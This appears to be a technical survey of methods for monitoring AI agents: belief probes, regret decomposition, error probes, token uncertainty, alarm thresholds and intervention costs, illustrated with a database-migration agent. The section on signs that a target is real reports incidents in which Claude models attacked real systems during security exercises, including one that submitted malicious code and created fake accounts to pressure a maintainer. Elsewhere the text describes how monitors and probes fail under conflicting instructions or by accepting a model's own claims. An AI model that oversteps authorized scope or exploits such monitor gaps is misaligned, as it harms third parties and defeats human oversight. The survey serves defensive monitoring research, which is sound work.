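$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{g(T(s,a))}}{\sum_{a'} e^{g(T(s,a'))}}$$

The researchers calculated $g$ as a weighted sum of the model's average activations in a state, choosing the weights that made the agent's actual moves most likely.

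In new states, the resulting values predicted 45% of the agent's moves when it reasoned first, but only 29% when it had to answer immediately. Guessing among four moves would get 25%. In a related experiment with a four-room maze, accuracy rose from 45% to 96% when the researchers fitted the values to the best moves instead of the agent's own. The activations therefore contain clearer information about the best move than about the move the agent will make.

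### Splitting the loss in two

With a decoded belief and a set of values, a researcher can calculate how much of a bad choice comes from uncertainty about the state. Let $Q(s,a) = g(T(s,a))$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The regret of an action is the value it gives up compared with the best action in that state. Averaging over the decoded belief gives the expected regret

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s,a')\Big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

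This compares the agent with someone who learns the true state before choosing. A fairer comparison is with the best single action for an agent that has only the belief $q$. That action is worth $\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_q[Q(s,a')]$, and adding and subtracting this amount splits the regret into two parts:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_q[Q(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_q[Q(s,a)]}_{R} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s,a')\Big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_q[Q(s,a')]}_{I}$$

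$R$ is the belief-action gap, the expected value the agent loses by not taking the best action under its own decoded state. $I$ is the value of perfect state information, the amount an agent could gain by learning the state before choosing an action. Neither can be negative, because no action has a higher expected value than the best one, and an agent that learns the state can still take the action it would have chosen otherwise.

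For example, suppose the probes give a 0.8 probability that the agent has the key, and the agent can either open the door or fetch the key.

| Action | Value with the key (0.8) | Value without the key (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Fetch the key | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Best action in each state | 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |

If the agent goes to fetch the key, its expected regret is 0.94 − 0.30 = 0.64. This is the sum of $R$, which is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and $I$, which is 0.94 − 0.80 = 0.14. Most of the regret comes from an action that doesn't fit the decoded belief. If the agent had tried the door, $R$ would be zero and $I$ would still be 0.14, because there is a one-in-five chance that it doesn't have the key.

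The split between $R$ and $I$ depends heavily on the probe. If the probe had given 0.5 instead of 0.8, opening the door would be worth 0.50 and fetching the key 0.45. Fetching the key would then have an $R$ of only 0.05 and an $I$ of 0.35. If the probe had given less than about 0.47, fetching the key would be the better choice and $R$ would be zero. So an overconfident probe can make a sensible action look inconsistent.

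### What changes with reasoning

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. They compared the move the agent made after reasoning with the move it chose when it had to answer immediately.

Before reasoning, the probes for the key and the door were 100% accurate in new states. This is unsurprising, because the prompt shows the door and whether the agent has the key. After reasoning, their accuracy fell to about 89%. The position probe found the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. It was within one step 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% after.

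The table shows averages for all decisions and for the 762 decisions in states that were not in the probes' training data. Entropy measures how spread out the decoded belief is, with 0 meaning complete certainty.

| Quantity | All, before | All, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
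| Value of state information $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with the decoded state, even though that state became less precise. The better decisions therefore didn't seem to come from a more precise representation of the maze.

However, part of the fall in $R$ may come from the method. A less precise decoded state can shift regret from $R$ to $I$ without any change in the agent's action, as in the example with a belief of 0.5. The researchers also fitted separate values for the two conditions, and the values for moves after reasoning predict those moves better, which tends to lower $R$. $R$ still fell from 0.514 to 0.288 in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both times, but the decoded belief became more spread out in those decisions too.

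### When the agent settles on a move

To find out when the agent settles on a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and had it choose a move each time. In 1,276 decisions, the preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the model typically wrote about 520 more tokens after that. In 753 of the decisions, the model also stated its choice in the text, a median of 523 tokens after the preference had settled.

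A monitor can't tell when the agent has settled on a move, because the preference could still change later in the reasoning. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling. Even when the agent gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference had a 9% chance of changing again. An early reading can give a warning, but the monitor still has to check the action the agent finally issues.

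These changes of preference rarely came from a corrected belief. The researchers also asked the model, at many points in its reasoning, whether it had the key, whether the door was open and which of the four neighbouring squares were walls. Across 682 changes in the preferred move, any of these six answers switched between correct and incorrect only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

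The answers did have some value as a warning. The researchers used the agent's confidence and its progress through the reasoning to predict whether a good preference would turn bad within the next three sentences. Adding the six answers to these inputs raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.273 to 0.334, compared with 0.066 for guessing.

Editing the agent's written reasoning often changed its move. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. It switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

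Edits to activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move to the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction. Replacing all of one layer's activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. These edits targeted the choice of move, so they don't show whether the agent uses the information that the key and door probes read.

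Arghal and colleagues tested more directly whether the model acts on the state information by patching in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in another place. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only at the grid's tokens or just before the action. The map that a probe reads at the end of the prompt may be a copy that the model doesn't need, because it can attend to the grid while it reasons.

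### Right facts, wrong actions

GPT-OSS-20B is a fairly small model, and a maze is much simpler than a server. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 18 systems on a wider range of tasks by asking them questions instead of reading their activations. They used 19,663 situations from household and cooking games, customer service, tool use, web browsing and coding. For each situation, they asked a system to choose the agent's next action and separately asked about facts such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying.

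Seventeen of the 18 systems choose from a list of actions in a single pass, without writing anything. The other, GPT-6.1, reasons before it chooses. The table shows five of the systems.

| System | Right action | All facts right | Wrong actions that followed correct answers to all factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.1% | 88.8% | 80.9% |
| Eikos-27B | 79.5% | 85.0% | 77.7% |
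| JEV | 76.3% | 83.3% | 73.1% |
| Kev-9B | 62.6% | 60.0% | 49.2% |

The last column understates how much factual mistakes matter. GPT-6.1 had every fact right in 94% of situations, so most of its wrong actions would occur there even if factual mistakes often led to wrong actions. It chose the wrong action in 10.5% of the situations where it had every fact right and in 29.9% of those where it had at least one fact wrong.

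Some actions marked wrong were as good as the official answer. When GPT-6.1 had every fact right but chose an action marked wrong, this was true 96% of the time in the cooking game and 34% of the time in the household game. But many errors are real, and different systems often make them in the same situations. In 141 situations, all 14 of the more capable fast systems had every fact right and still chose wrongly. If their errors were unrelated, we would not expect this to happen even once. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in only 40% of these situations.

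A wrong action after correct answers points to a failure of decision only if the questions covered everything the decision depends on. Li and colleagues turn this into a test. Let $S$ be a group of situations in which all the factual questions have the same answers, and $G(s)$ the set of right actions in situation $s$. The questions are sufficient if

$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset$$

Answers are sufficient for a decision when at least one action is right in every situation that fits them. For the migration agent, knowing that a backup exists isn't sufficient for deciding whether to drop the table, because the backup could be complete or corrupt.

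The researchers then built 1,200 situations that pass the test. Each contains a ranked list of four rules, a default action, and a log of events that determines which rules apply. JEV, a commercial model, answered almost all the factual questions correctly, and it always chose the right action when given only a list of the facts. When it had to work from the log, it chose correctly 79.1% of the time. In half of its 251 errors, it applied a rule whose condition was true but skipped one with higher priority. In most of the others, it acted on a true fact that the rules didn't mention.

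Adding JEV's own answers to its prompt raised its accuracy to 96.8%. When ordinary code applied the rules to those answers, 99.6% of the actions were right, so JEV had the necessary information but often failed to combine it.

GPT-6.1 showed a different pattern. It was right 92.8% of the time when given the log and every time when given the list of facts, but it had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. Most of its errors in the test were therefore mistakes about the state, which a state monitor could in principle find.

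In a customer service test, the researchers changed one field in a record so that company policy required a different tool call. Four of the fast systems, including JEV and Gemma-4-31B, answered every factual question about the changed records correctly but switched to the required call in only 22% to 57% of cases. An agent with this weakness could correctly report that a backup is gone and still make the call that would have been right if the backup existed.

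Even complete facts don't always help with open-ended tasks. In the household game, giving JEV the facts a planner would need raised its accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while giving it the next subgoal raised accuracy by 16.3 points. The agent may have the location of every object and still fail to infer that it should wash the plate before putting it away.

Asking a model about a fact can also prompt it to look up something it ignored when choosing, so these results don't show what it represented at the time. Gong's N-back probes provide more direct evidence, though from a simpler task.

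### Signs that a target is real

Several cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026 raise the same question with higher stakes. In September, Anthropic analysed incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but configuration errors had left it open. They often wrote that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic at first thought this belief had led them to attack real targets. After investigating further, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

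The incident that worried the company most involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the tool outputs from this run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. The model could recognize the evidence but discounted it in context.

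The researchers then replayed parts of the run with different evidence. In replays from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, stronger signs of a real system raised how often it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. An unambiguous statement that a server was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the original plan, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

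Reminding the model which systems were part of the exercise also helped, but not for long. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The model may have represented more doubt than it expressed, but the evidence from its activations is weak. Researchers applied natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to 234 actions for which the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Autoencoders sometimes invent details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

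Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in another incident. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often.

In a separate incident, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluation in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm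 real people. The paper also reports similar results for models from other companies.

Both investigations relied partly on simulated replays, where a model is right to call its target simulated. But the targets in the original incidents were real, and in the incidents Anthropic analysed, the models had plenty of evidence that they were.

### What a check on beliefs would miss

Suppose a monitor raised an alarm for every factual mistake in Li and colleagues' main test and for nothing else. The table shows how often each combination of facts and actions occurred with GPT-6.1.

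| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| All facts right | 84.4% | 9.9% |
| At least one fact wrong | 4.0% | 1.7% |

The monitor would raise an alarm in 5.7% of situations and catch only 15% of the wrong actions. About 70% of its alarms would be false, meaning they would interrupt a correct action. With JEV, it would catch 27% of the wrong actions, and 62% of its alarms would be false. Checking only the facts that matter for the next action should reduce false alarms, but the monitor would still miss every wrong action the agent chose when it had the facts right.

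To catch those, a monitor has to compare the action with the state. It could calculate $R$ and stop any action that is much worse than another under the decoded state. But $R$ depends on the agent's own inferred values. If the migration agent's values reward only finishing, dropping the table without a backup produces no gap. A developer who wants to protect the data should therefore supply the values, or write a rule that forbids dropping a table without a backup. Li and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary code should apply such rules.

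A monitor also shouldn't excuse a harmful action because the agent seems to believe the action is harmless. Anthropic tested monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. With a list of the machines that belong to the exercise, a monitor could block connections to any others, whatever the model believes about them. This would also have stopped Claude Opus 4.7, which knew its target was real.

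## Detecting a wrong tool call before it runs

An agent can choose the wrong action even when it has all its facts right, as GPT-6.1 sometimes did in Li and colleagues' tests. An error probe, which researchers train on tool calls labelled as right or wrong, might catch such mistakes because it can use any sign of an error in the activations, whatever the cause.

An error probe outputs only a number, such as a 0.8 probability that the call is wrong, and the operator still has to find out why. A state probe is more informative because it points to a fact that the operator can check.

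The labels also determine what the probe learns. Most studies label a call wrong if it differs from an answer key. The migration agent's task requires it to drop the old table, and its command names the right table. A probe trained on such labels could score the command as correct even if no backup exists.

### Reading the finished call

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) tested an error probe on calls to tools such as calculators and loan planners. They counted a call as wrong if its function name or arguments differed from the reference call. The probe is a small neural network classifier that uses last-layer activations from three parts of the finished call: the start of the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket. The model computes these activations anyway, so scoring a call before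 the harness runs it takes almost no extra computation.

The highest accuracy was 86%, for GPT-OSS-20B. But 76% of that model's calls were right, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 76% accurate. The table shows this comparison for all three models.

| Model | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy with no alarms | Wrong calls caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
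| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | 34% |

A simpler method is to have the model write the call three times and raise an alarm if the versions disagree. For GPT-OSS-20B, this caught 79% of the wrong calls with almost no false alarms, though it needs several times as much computation. The probe caught 53% of the wrong calls. Healy and colleagues conclude that their probe catches more errors than this method, but the 86% they use for GPT-OSS-20B is an average over right and wrong calls.

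In a much larger study, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, 750 short requests each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They then trained a separate linear probe for every fifth layer, using the activations at the last token of the finished call. Their main analysis leaves out models that got about a fifth or more of the calls wrong.

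Most of the remaining models had an AUROC above 0.80 in most layers. The AUROC was on average about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. It peaked in the middle to late layers, so the last layer, which Healy and colleagues used, may not be the best choice.

The probes also detected kinds of errors that were missing from their training data. Yeats and colleagues trained probes on calls with wrong values, missing arguments or broken syntax, then tested them on unnecessary calls and calls with invented names or arguments of the wrong type. The AUROC was above 0.75 for many models, and higher for large ones. Yeats and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect incorrectness in general. Such a probe would be valuable because ordinary software can reject a call with a missing date but not one with a valid but wrong date.

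There may be a simpler explanation for part of these results. Of the 750 requests, 600 involve Python and 150 involve Java or JavaScript, which the models handle much worse. Qwen3-8B got 96% of the Python calls right but only 61% of the others. Suppose a detector ignored the call and flagged every Java or JavaScript request. According to the published accuracy figures, it would catch 59 of Qwen3-8B's 84 errors, a hit rate $H$ of 0.70, and flag 91 of its 666 correct calls, a false-alarm rate $F$ of 0.14. For a detector with only two possible scores,

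$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + H - F}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.70 - 0.14}{2} = 0.78$$

This is close to the 0.80 that most of the probes exceeded. If every kind of error is more common in Java and JavaScript, the language could also explain some of the transfer between kinds of errors.

Results from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provide some evidence that probes can do more than this. The model performed about equally badly in all three languages, yet its probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 in a separate test. But almost four fifths of its errors were arguments of the wrong type, so the probes may mainly detect that one kind of error.

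### The model's own uncertainty

Developers can also get a warning signal without training anything. A model may give its tokens lower probabilities when it is unsure about a call. If $p_t$ is the probability of the token it wrote at position $t$, the uncertainty of the whole call is

$$U = -\sum_t \ln p_t$$

A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing, while one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69.

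Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested this score on Python requests from the same leaderboard, using eight models with up to 12 billion parameters. The score's average AUROC was 0.76 when they combined four types of task. Sampling ten versions of each call and measuring how much they varied worked no better.

The format of a tool call leaves little room for choice. The models gave the average token in a call a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 when they answered factual questions, so their uncertainty was concentrated in a few tokens. In one wrong call, a Qwen model added the argument year=1882, which the correct call didn't include. "Year" was one of the few tokens the model was at all uncertain about.

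Acting on this uncertainty can prevent errors. In tasks that required choosing among several tools and making several calls, the models got 79% of requests right. When Ye and colleagues discarded the 30% of requests with the most uncertain calls, accuracy on the rest was 86%. They used a version of the score that counts only tokens with a real effect on the call.

These two studies don't show whether a probe or token uncertainty is better at detecting wrong tool calls. Yeats and colleagues report higher AUROC values, but their requests included the harder languages, and the studies mostly used different models.

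One clear advantage of a probe is that it can give a warning before the model writes anything. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over two or three example requests for each tool. They compared the activations for a new request with each tool's average. When the two closest tools were nearly tied, the model was more likely to call the wrong one. Using the gap between them to detect wrong calls gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models, although each model made only 13 to 61 errors.

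Comparing the probabilities of the full tool names worked about as well but took much longer. Neither method would help if the agent chose the right tool but gave it the address of the wrong database.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about false answers in ordinary text. Above 410 million parameters, a model's confidence in its output detected errors at least about as well as a probe did. The paper recommends probes mainly when a warning has to come before the first token.

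### Longer tasks and conflicting instructions

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, compared the two approaches on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in settings such as banking and travel. They ran the agents under normal conditions and under three kinds of attack, but trained the probes only on normal runs.

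One of the uncertainty scores was the average entropy of the tokens in the call. With $p_t(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, the entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \ln p_t(v)$$

Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one next token and 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. The table shows the AUROC for detecting a wrong call.

| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash, probe | GLM-4.6V-Flash, entropy | Qwen2.5-7B, probe | Qwen2.5-7B, entropy | Qwen2.5-14B, probe | Qwen2.5-14B, entropy |
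|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.695 | 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676 | 0.723 | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| System override | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.431 | 0.758 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.642 | 0.799 | 0.731 | 0.759 |

Entropy scored higher in all twelve comparisons. After correction for the number of tests, the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-14B under system override, in which the agent receives conflicting instructions. The probe's AUROC of 0.431 means that it usually gave a wrong call a lower score than a right one.

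The three probe studies differ in several ways that could affect their results.

| | Healy and colleagues | Yeats and colleagues | Bhandari and Lingthep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last | Every fifth | Last |
| Tokens | Three parts of the finished call | Last token of the finished call | Last token before the call |
| Task | Single calls | Single requests | Up to eight tool steps |
| Test conditions | Same as in training | Same as in training | Normal runs and three kinds of attack |

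The most important difference is probably that Bhandari and Lingthep's probe used a token from before the call, while the entropy score came from the call itself. If a model chooses the right tool and then becomes unsure about an argument, entropy can reflect this but the probe can't. The probes also had little training data, about 340 steps per model. A probe on a middle layer at the end of the call might do better on the same tasks.

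These differences don't explain the drop to 0.431, because the same probe reached about 0.70 or more in the other three conditions. Conflicting instructions may shift the activations in a direction that the probe learned to associate with correct calls, but Bhandari and Lingthep did not test for a cause. An operator could not have noticed the failure from the probe's output alone, because the probe still scored every call.

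Developers should therefore start with token uncertainty and add a probe only if it improves detection on their own agent's tasks. The improvement may be small. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to signals from the model's output raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06 in four tests, none of which involved tool calls.

Token uncertainty can also fail to predict errors. In some setups tested in *AlphaDiana* (2026), agents gave long wrong answers with low entropy, and the relation between entropy and errors changed with the harness. A confident mistake is also the main danger in the migration, because an agent that wrongly represents the backup as existing has no reason to be uncertain about the command to drop the table.

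State probes may hold up better when conditions change. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a probe to decode which attribute belongs to an entity in a list, and treated a mismatch between the probe's output and the model's answer as a sign of error. The researchers then changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the number of competing items without retraining the probe. It detected errors better than the model's own confidence in all six models, by an average of 0.10. However, this was a short recall task.

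### A detected mistake and a failed task

An agent's activations may contain evidence of a mistake even when the agent is confidently wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, looked for such evidence in arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some runs, they replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong number, such as one that was off by one or ten times too large, and later steps built on it. They then trained linear probes to tell these corrupted runs from clean ones.

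They evaluated each probe on two targets. With $s$ for the probe's score,

$$A_{\text{detect}} = P\big(s_{\text{corrupted}} > s_{\text{clean}}\big), \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = P\big(s_{\text{harmed}} > s_{\text{unharmed}}\big)$$

The second target covers only corrupted runs. A run counts as harmed if the model solves the clean version of the problem but gets the corrupted version wrong.

In five tests on small Qwen and Llama models, $A_{\text{detect}}$ was above 0.98 and $A_{\text{fail}}$ was between 0.47 and 0.53. The probe also detected kinds of errors that were absent from its training data, with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case. The best score based on token probabilities reached only 0.69. The four models that answered without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in their answers.

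A small example shows how the same probe can do well on one target and badly on the other. Suppose two clean runs score 0.03 and 0.05, two harmed runs score 0.99 and 0.96, and two unharmed runs score 0.98 and 0.97. All four corrupted runs score higher than both clean runs, so $A_{\text{detect}}$ is 1. But the harmed run scores higher in only two of the four harmed-unharmed pairs, so $A_{\text{fail}}$ is 0.5. The probe responds to the wrong number in the context, but whether that number spoils the final answer depends on what the model does next, such as whether it recalculates the earlier step.

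Goel and colleagues trained the probe only to detect corruption, so the result doesn't rule out that activations contain information about failure. The test of failure prediction also has a weakness, because a problem that a model would have failed anyway counts as unharmed. The models that answered without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so many of the "unharmed" runs ended in a wrong answer.

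Even so, an operator would need to respond differently to the two targets. If a harness's summary omits the backup's deletion, a corruption probe might detect that something in the context is wrong, provided that other text conflicts with the summary. It might then raise an alarm at every later step, even those unrelated to the backup. The operator would know to check the record but not which command is dangerous.

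Predicting whether a whole task will fail is even harder, although some published results look impressive. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Doomed from the Start* that linear probes could predict failure from the agent's first action in a crafting game and a shopping task. Scores based on the agent's behaviour became useful only after three or four rounds.

Such probes may recognize hard tasks instead of runs that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A detector that gives every run of the harder task a high score has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but it doesn't predict which attempts at either task will fail.

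The usual AUROC mixes comparisons between tasks with comparisons between attempts at the same task. If $w$ is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task,

$$A_{\text{all}} = w\,A_{\text{same task}} + (1 - w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues highlight $w$ for two datasets. It was below 0.0007 in both, so we can infer almost nothing about $A_{\text{same task}}$ from the overall AUROC. When they compared only attempts at the same task by the same model, early predictors, including linear probes on activations, scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In one dataset, a predictor based on the agent's behaviour improved from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty.

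One reason is that agents change course. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied long research tasks in which agents often abandoned one line of search for another. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty had an average AUROC above 0.60, but the agents' stated confidence at the end reached an AUROC of 0.85. Developers who want a monitor to stop a particular tool call should therefore train it to predict whether that call is wrong, and test it on right and wrong calls from the same task.

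### How many alarms are right

How many alarms are right depends on how rare wrong calls are. With $\pi$ for the share of calls that are wrong, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1 - \pi)F}$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 tool calls are wrong, and a probe flags 90% of the wrong calls and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 18 wrong calls and 98 correct ones, so about one in six of its 116 alarms is right.

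Yeats and colleagues measured much higher false-alarm rates. At thresholds that caught 90% of wrong calls, the rates averaged about 34% for the largest models and between 50% and 60% for models with about 8 billion parameters. The table shows the effect of these rates on the same 1,000 calls.

| False-alarm rate | Good calls flagged | Total alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 18 | 36 | 50% |
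| 10% | 98 | 116 | 16% |
| 34% (70 billion parameters) | 333 | 351 | 5% |
| 50% (about 8 billion parameters) | 490 | 508 | 4% |
| 60% (about 8 billion parameters) | 588 | 606 | 3% |

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.8% for half of the alarms to be right. The measured rates are also uncertain. Each model's test set had about 225 calls, of which only about 20 to 36 were wrong, so two or three wrong calls could determine where the threshold fell.

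False alarms add up over a task. If they occur independently at each call, the chance of at least one in $n$ correct calls is

$$1 - (1 - F)^n$$

Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a false-alarm rate of 5% per call gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten calls and a 64% chance in twenty. At a rate of 34%, the chance is 98% for ten calls. Real false alarms often cluster in the same tasks, which would lower these figures, but an agent can make hundreds of calls, which would raise them.

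Gao also shows that a high AUROC can be misleading. In one experiment, monitors read an agent's activations to predict whether it would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Each case consisted of ten attempts. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Two other monitors had thresholds set for false alarms in 10% of cases but raised them in 19% and 20%.

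A developer needs data from many separate tasks to set the monitor's threshold, because calls within one task tend to resemble each other. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent safe cases to set a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds only if later tasks resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and it doesn't cover how many wrong calls the monitor will catch.

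## What to do when the monitor raises an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm about a tool call, the harness can check the facts behind the call, hold the call until a person reviews it, or have the model try again. The right choice depends partly on whether the alarm points to a particular fact or only indicates that an error is likely.

### Having the model try again

Goel and colleagues tested three responses to an error probe's alarm on their arithmetic problems. Re-prompting adds an instruction to recheck the work. Replacing the earlier step has the model redo the step before the alarm, and the new answer replaces the old one in the context. In branching and picking, the model writes four versions of the next step, and the monitor keeps the one with the lowest error score. The table shows the results for 65 runs of Qwen2.5-3B with a planted error.

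| Response | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Re-prompting | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing the earlier step | 21 | 16 |
| Branching and picking | 4 | 1 |

Goel and colleagues write in their abstract that re-prompting breaks about as many answers as it rescues, but in these runs it rescued none and broke none. Replacing the earlier step had the largest net gain. It rescued seven answers and broke one when the planted error was a wrong unit, but rescued two and broke four when the error was a wrong percentage. These small models solve fewer than a third of the problems even without a planted error, so the redone step may often be wrong too.

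Branching rarely made a correct answer wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected four wrong answers and introduced no new errors. But it increased inference compute about tenfold, which is a lot for so few corrections.

Replacing an agent's earlier step also does not undo any changes that step made to the environment. For example, rewriting the line about the backup does not restore the deleted file. Branching avoids this problem as long as the harness runs only the chosen command.

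*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) derives a condition for when stepping in helps. Suppose a share $p$ of runs would fail, and an intervention rescues a share $r$ of those and derails a share $d$ of the others. The success rate then changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. With a rescue rate of 30% and a derailment rate of 10%, more than 25% of runs must be heading for failure. If the monitor steps in only after an alarm, $p$ is the share of correct alarms, which can easily be below 25% when errors are rare. In the paper's experiments, even perfect prediction of failures would have raised success by at most 4 to 8 percentage points.

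### Checking the facts behind a command

A state monitor can do more than ask for another attempt, because the harness can check the fact it points to. Before each tool call, the full procedure could be:

1. List the command's preconditions. Software can find some of them in the command itself, such as a file that it reads. Others have to come from written rules, such as "drop a table only if a backup exists".
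2. Decode what the model represents about each precondition, with a probe or by querying a copy of the agent.
3. Compare the decoded state with the precondition and with the log of earlier commands and their results. From any disagreement, estimate the probability $q$ that the precondition is false.
4. Multiply $q$ by the loss $L$ that the command would cause if the precondition were false.
5. Compare this expected loss with the cost $c$ of a fresh check and the cost $h$ of asking a person, and take the cheapest option.

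If a check and a person would each reliably prevent the loss, the expected cost of the best choice is

$$\min(qL,\; c,\; h)$$

The harness should also ask a person when no check can settle the matter, or when a check finds a problem that the agent can't fix. For example, the migration agent may be unable to make a new backup because the disk is full.

### The database decision in numbers

Suppose the agent is about to drop the old table, and there is a 2% chance that the backup is missing and a 10% chance that the new table is damaged. Reconstructing the records without a backup would cost $200,000, so dropping the table without one has an expected loss of $20,000. Asking a person costs $20, and running a command to look for the backup file costs one cent.

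Running the drop immediately has an expected loss of 0.02 × $20,000 = $400, so the file check is by far the best option. A state probe could make the check unnecessary only if its reading were reassuring enough. Suppose the probe catches 90% of missing backups and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The chance that the backup is missing is then, after an alarm and after no alarm,

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27, \qquad \frac{0.02 \times 0.1}{0.02 \times 0.1 + 0.98 \times 0.95} \approx 0.002$$

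Even when the probe raises no alarm, the expected loss from not checking the file is about $43, thousands of times the cost of checking. The harness should therefore check the file whether or not the probe raises an alarm, so the probe adds nothing. Skipping the check would make sense only if the chance of a missing backup were below one in two million.

The answer changes when the check is expensive. A backup can be damaged, and the only way to be sure it works may be to restore it on a spare machine, which might cost $100. With the same probabilities, this test is worth running after an alarm, when the expected loss is about $5,400, but not after a reassuring reading. The table shows the average cost per command, excluding the small cost of making a new backup.

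| Policy | Missing backup, $0.01 check | Damaged backup, $100 check |
|---|---|---|
| Run the command without checking | $400 | $400 |
| Always check | $0.01 | $100 |
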